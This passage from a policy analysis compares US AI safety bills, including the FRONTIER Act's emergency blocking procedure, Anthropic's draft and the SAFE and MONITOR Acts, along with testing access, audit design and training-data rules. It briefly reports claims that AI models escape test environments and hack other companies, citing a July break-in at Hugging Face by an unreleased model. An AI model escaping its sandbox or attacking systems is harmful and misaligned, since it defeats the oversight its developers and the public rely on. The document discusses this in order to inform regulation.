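The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a detailed blocking procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If Halyard's model met this definition, the case might go as follows:

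1. On March 1 the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. Halyard would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. Halyard has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by April 10 at the latest.
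4. The provisional order expires by April 15, after 45 days. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written reasons before then.
5. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
6. Halyard can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

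Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could intervene before the final order only on constitutional grounds. A mistake could therefore cost a company that earned $10 billion a year from a model about $1.2 billion in 45 days.

Anthropic offered lawmakers a draft bill that puts the burden on the government to justify blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only for an imminent risk roughly as large as those in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that they would first have to persuade a federal court. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how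 blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That omission would matter most for an open-weight model, because people could download permanent copies while the case was in court.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

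SAFE addresses the same worry about AI that speeds up its own development. It would let the institute require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the institute to ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

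| Proposal | Latest known stage | Who would test | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's founding bill | Approved in committee, June 2026 | The institute, by agreement | Nobody |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed private evaluators | No emergency power |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Announced in autumn 2025 | Energy Department | Release has to wait for testing |
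| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised by Trahan | Licensed private evaluators | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Shown to lawmakers, October 2026 | Registered private evaluators | A federal court |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in December 2026 | Independent organisations | The regulator, which must approve releases |

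Other members have proposed narrower or less developed measures. A July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a measure that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer has Obernolte's formal support, though, and SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

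Bills that haven't passed will expire with this Congress in January. Democrats will control the next one, so Cantwell could chair the Senate committee that handles such bills.

### The case for compulsion

The argument for compulsory testing with the institute's help rests on four premises:

1. Voluntary access leaves gaps in which models the institute can test, and when.
2. Those gaps matter for serious harm.
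3. Tests are good enough to base legal decisions on.
4. A measurement body can support enforcement without losing candour or trust.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who pushed to keep the June order voluntary, is the main opponent of the claim about gaps. Voluntary testing may get more help from companies, since one that wants its model tested may lend its engineers and switch off its filters, while one that is just obeying the law may hand over only what the law requires. But cooperation works only with companies that choose it. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that this is why Congress has to require independent monitors at every company. Meta, for example, signed the September accord but isn't among the five companies known to have testing agreements with the institute. A law could also set a minimum testing period, so that companies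 couldn't release a model within days of handing it over.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instruction to study "demonstrable" risks suggests an objection to the claim about serious harm. No AI model is known to have caused a disaster as large as the FRONTIER Act describes, so Congress might be imposing costs to prevent a hypothetical event. Rep. Sara Jacobs replies, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies' models already break out of test environments and hack other companies. The July break-in at Hugging Face demonstrated that risk, although it fell far short of a catastrophe.

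The break-in involved an unreleased model, so a law aimed at this danger would have to cover, as FRONTIER and SAFE do, models that companies are still testing or using internally. Such a law would still do little about Chinese developers, who are only months behind in hacking. But even a few months would give a hospital time to repair flaws that American tests had revealed.

NIST's outline for a testing standard avoids specific technical requirements because the methods are changing too fast, which is a good objection to relying on tests. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection by requiring evaluators to submit their methods for approval and taking away their licences if the methods become obsolete.

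The act's own standard of safety is harder to apply because evaluators would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Halyard's model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might cause a $50 billion disaster. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 20% chance, so two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions.

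Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Officials could justify an emergency order if testers saw the model take over a simulated hospital, for example, but to justify a licence they would need evidence that the model is safe. Current methods therefore support a duty to submit models for testing, and emergency orders in clear cases, much better than they support MONITOR's licences.

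American aviation gives the best reason to doubt that testers can help enforce the law and still be trusted. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their own mistakes and near-misses. Many didn't want to report them to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the following year NASA, which had no such power, took over the reports. AI engineers might likewise tell the institute about a near-miss but call a lawyer before talking to a regulator. The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for many accidental violations that pilots reported promptly. Congress could copy both measures by letting the institute receive voluntary reports and limiting what a regulator could do with them.

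Sacks raises a different problem of trust, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In regulatory capture, an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, for example by supporting requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford. In effect, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte replies in a statement that the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds protect small companies from unnecessary red tape.

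Another weakness is that the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a company might build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

Anthropic's draft partly supports Sacks's suspicion, but the risk it shows is that audits would be too lenient. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has since said it will revise that wording. But companies could also capture the voluntary system Sacks prefers, since the White House worked out its framework with them in private and won't publish it.

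A statute could even limit political pressure on companies. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would help address the fear that officials are building an informal licensing system. But the Commerce Secretary could issue an order without the under secretary's agreement, or ignore an evaluator's warning, so one political appointee would still have broad discretion.

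### Keeping measurement apart from enforcement

Congress has given NIST a technical role in regulation before without making it the regulator. After disputed punch-card ballots held up the result of the 2000 presidential election, the Help America Vote Act of 2002 created a system for testing voting machines:

1. A committee chaired by NIST's director drafts guidelines on matters such as accuracy, security and access for disabled voters.
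2. The Election Assistance Commission, a separate agency, decides whether to adopt them.
3. NIST evaluates private laboratories and recommends the good ones, and the commission votes on whether to accredit them.
4. An accredited laboratory tests a manufacturer's machine, and the commission decides whether to certify it.
5. Each state decides whether to require certified machines. Most use some part of the federal programme.

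NIST never has to ban a machine, and an official who wants to save a bad one from a ban can't do it by pressuring NIST alone. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the institute could write test methods and check laboratories while another office decided what to do about Halyard.

The division of labour also gives the system more ways to fail. The commission had too few members to adopt new guidelines from late 2010 until early 2015, while technology kept changing. The division does not keep politicians out either. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to amend the guidelines to advise against counting votes from barcodes on most ballots.

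ABC News contrasts AI testing with the government's crash tests for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets binding safety standards, but carmakers certify their own cars before selling them. The agency then buys some from dealers, tests them and can order a recall. In a separate programme, it crashes cars and publishes star ratings. Carmakers can legally sell a car with a poor rating, but the rating can reduce sales.

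The agency therefore both measures and enforces, so it is a better example of secure access than of keeping those roles separate. It can publish an embarrassing rating without worrying that the manufacturer will withhold next year's model, because it can buy that one too. It also rates American and foreign cars on the same tests, while the institute has published far more about Chinese models than American ones. Compulsory access would let the institute do the same for AI, though a developer can change a chatbot overnight.

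The third design would have the government supervise private evaluators. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, fund them with voluntary fees from companies, and assign them to audits. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, so they don't want to rely on an agency for all the testing.

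Assigning auditors would remove a conflict of interest that the FRONTIER Act leaves in place by letting each company choose its own licensed evaluator. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found good evidence that this matters in a two-year experiment with pollution audits at several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

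The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assignment alone would work. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI company's safety rules are adequate. The Federation's fees are optional, and the companies with the most to hide might decline to pay them. Congress could fix this by making participation compulsory for the largest developers and having the institute repeat a random sample of the evaluators' tests.

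### Compulsory rules for data

Members of Congress have paid less attention to training data than to testing. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have NIST pilot a template for describing models and associated data. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists items such as the model's name, its supported languages and the date its training data end. Trahan's office also acknowledged that the draft would suspend California's training data law, AB 2013, so a pilot could have replaced a compulsory disclosure. The July FRONTIER text would probably not affect AB 2013, because it overrides state disclosure rules only on catastrophic risks.

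The CLEAR Act, from Schiff and Republican Senator John Curtis, would require some disclosure nationally. Before releasing a generative model, a developer would have to send the Register of Copyrights a detailed summary of the copyrighted works it used, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). Nearly everything people write online is under copyright, so a chatbot developer that used TownTalk might have to account for most of its 60 million posts. A list of the 9,000 forums would be far more practical, but it could expose the people on the HIV forum.

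Confidential inspection would avoid some of this conflict. Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act could demand unredacted records and any other information reasonably necessary for their work, which might include training data. They could check whether a company had filtered out dangerous virology without publishing the list of what it removed. But they would inspect only the largest companies, and only for catastrophic risks, so they would have no reason to check training data for people's phone numbers.

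A general documentation rule would burden small developers more than large ones. Suppose a three-person company trains a model on 40 datasets, and each takes six hours to document. The work would take 240 hours, or 80 per person. A company with 2,000 employees and ten times as many datasets would spend 2,400 hours, or just over one hour per employee. Congress could reduce the burden by requiring whoever sells or publishes a dataset to document it once, so that every later user could attach the same record.

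The cost of complying with a content rule would depend on which content it covered. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter was cheap to run, but a small company would find it very hard to assemble the papers and labelled examples needed to build one. The institute could supply a filter, but publishing it would also help attackers find what it misses.

Checking images against lists of known child abuse material is a much better candidate for a compulsory rule, because the rule would be precise and the material is already illegal to keep. But the size thresholds that suit catastrophic risk would be too high here. Training the early versions of Stable Diffusion took less than 1% of the computing power that would bring a developer under the FRONTIER Act. A useful rule would have to cover even very small developers, such as the three-person greeting-card team. They would need access to the lists,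 preferably through a free checking service, and legal protection for reporting what they found.
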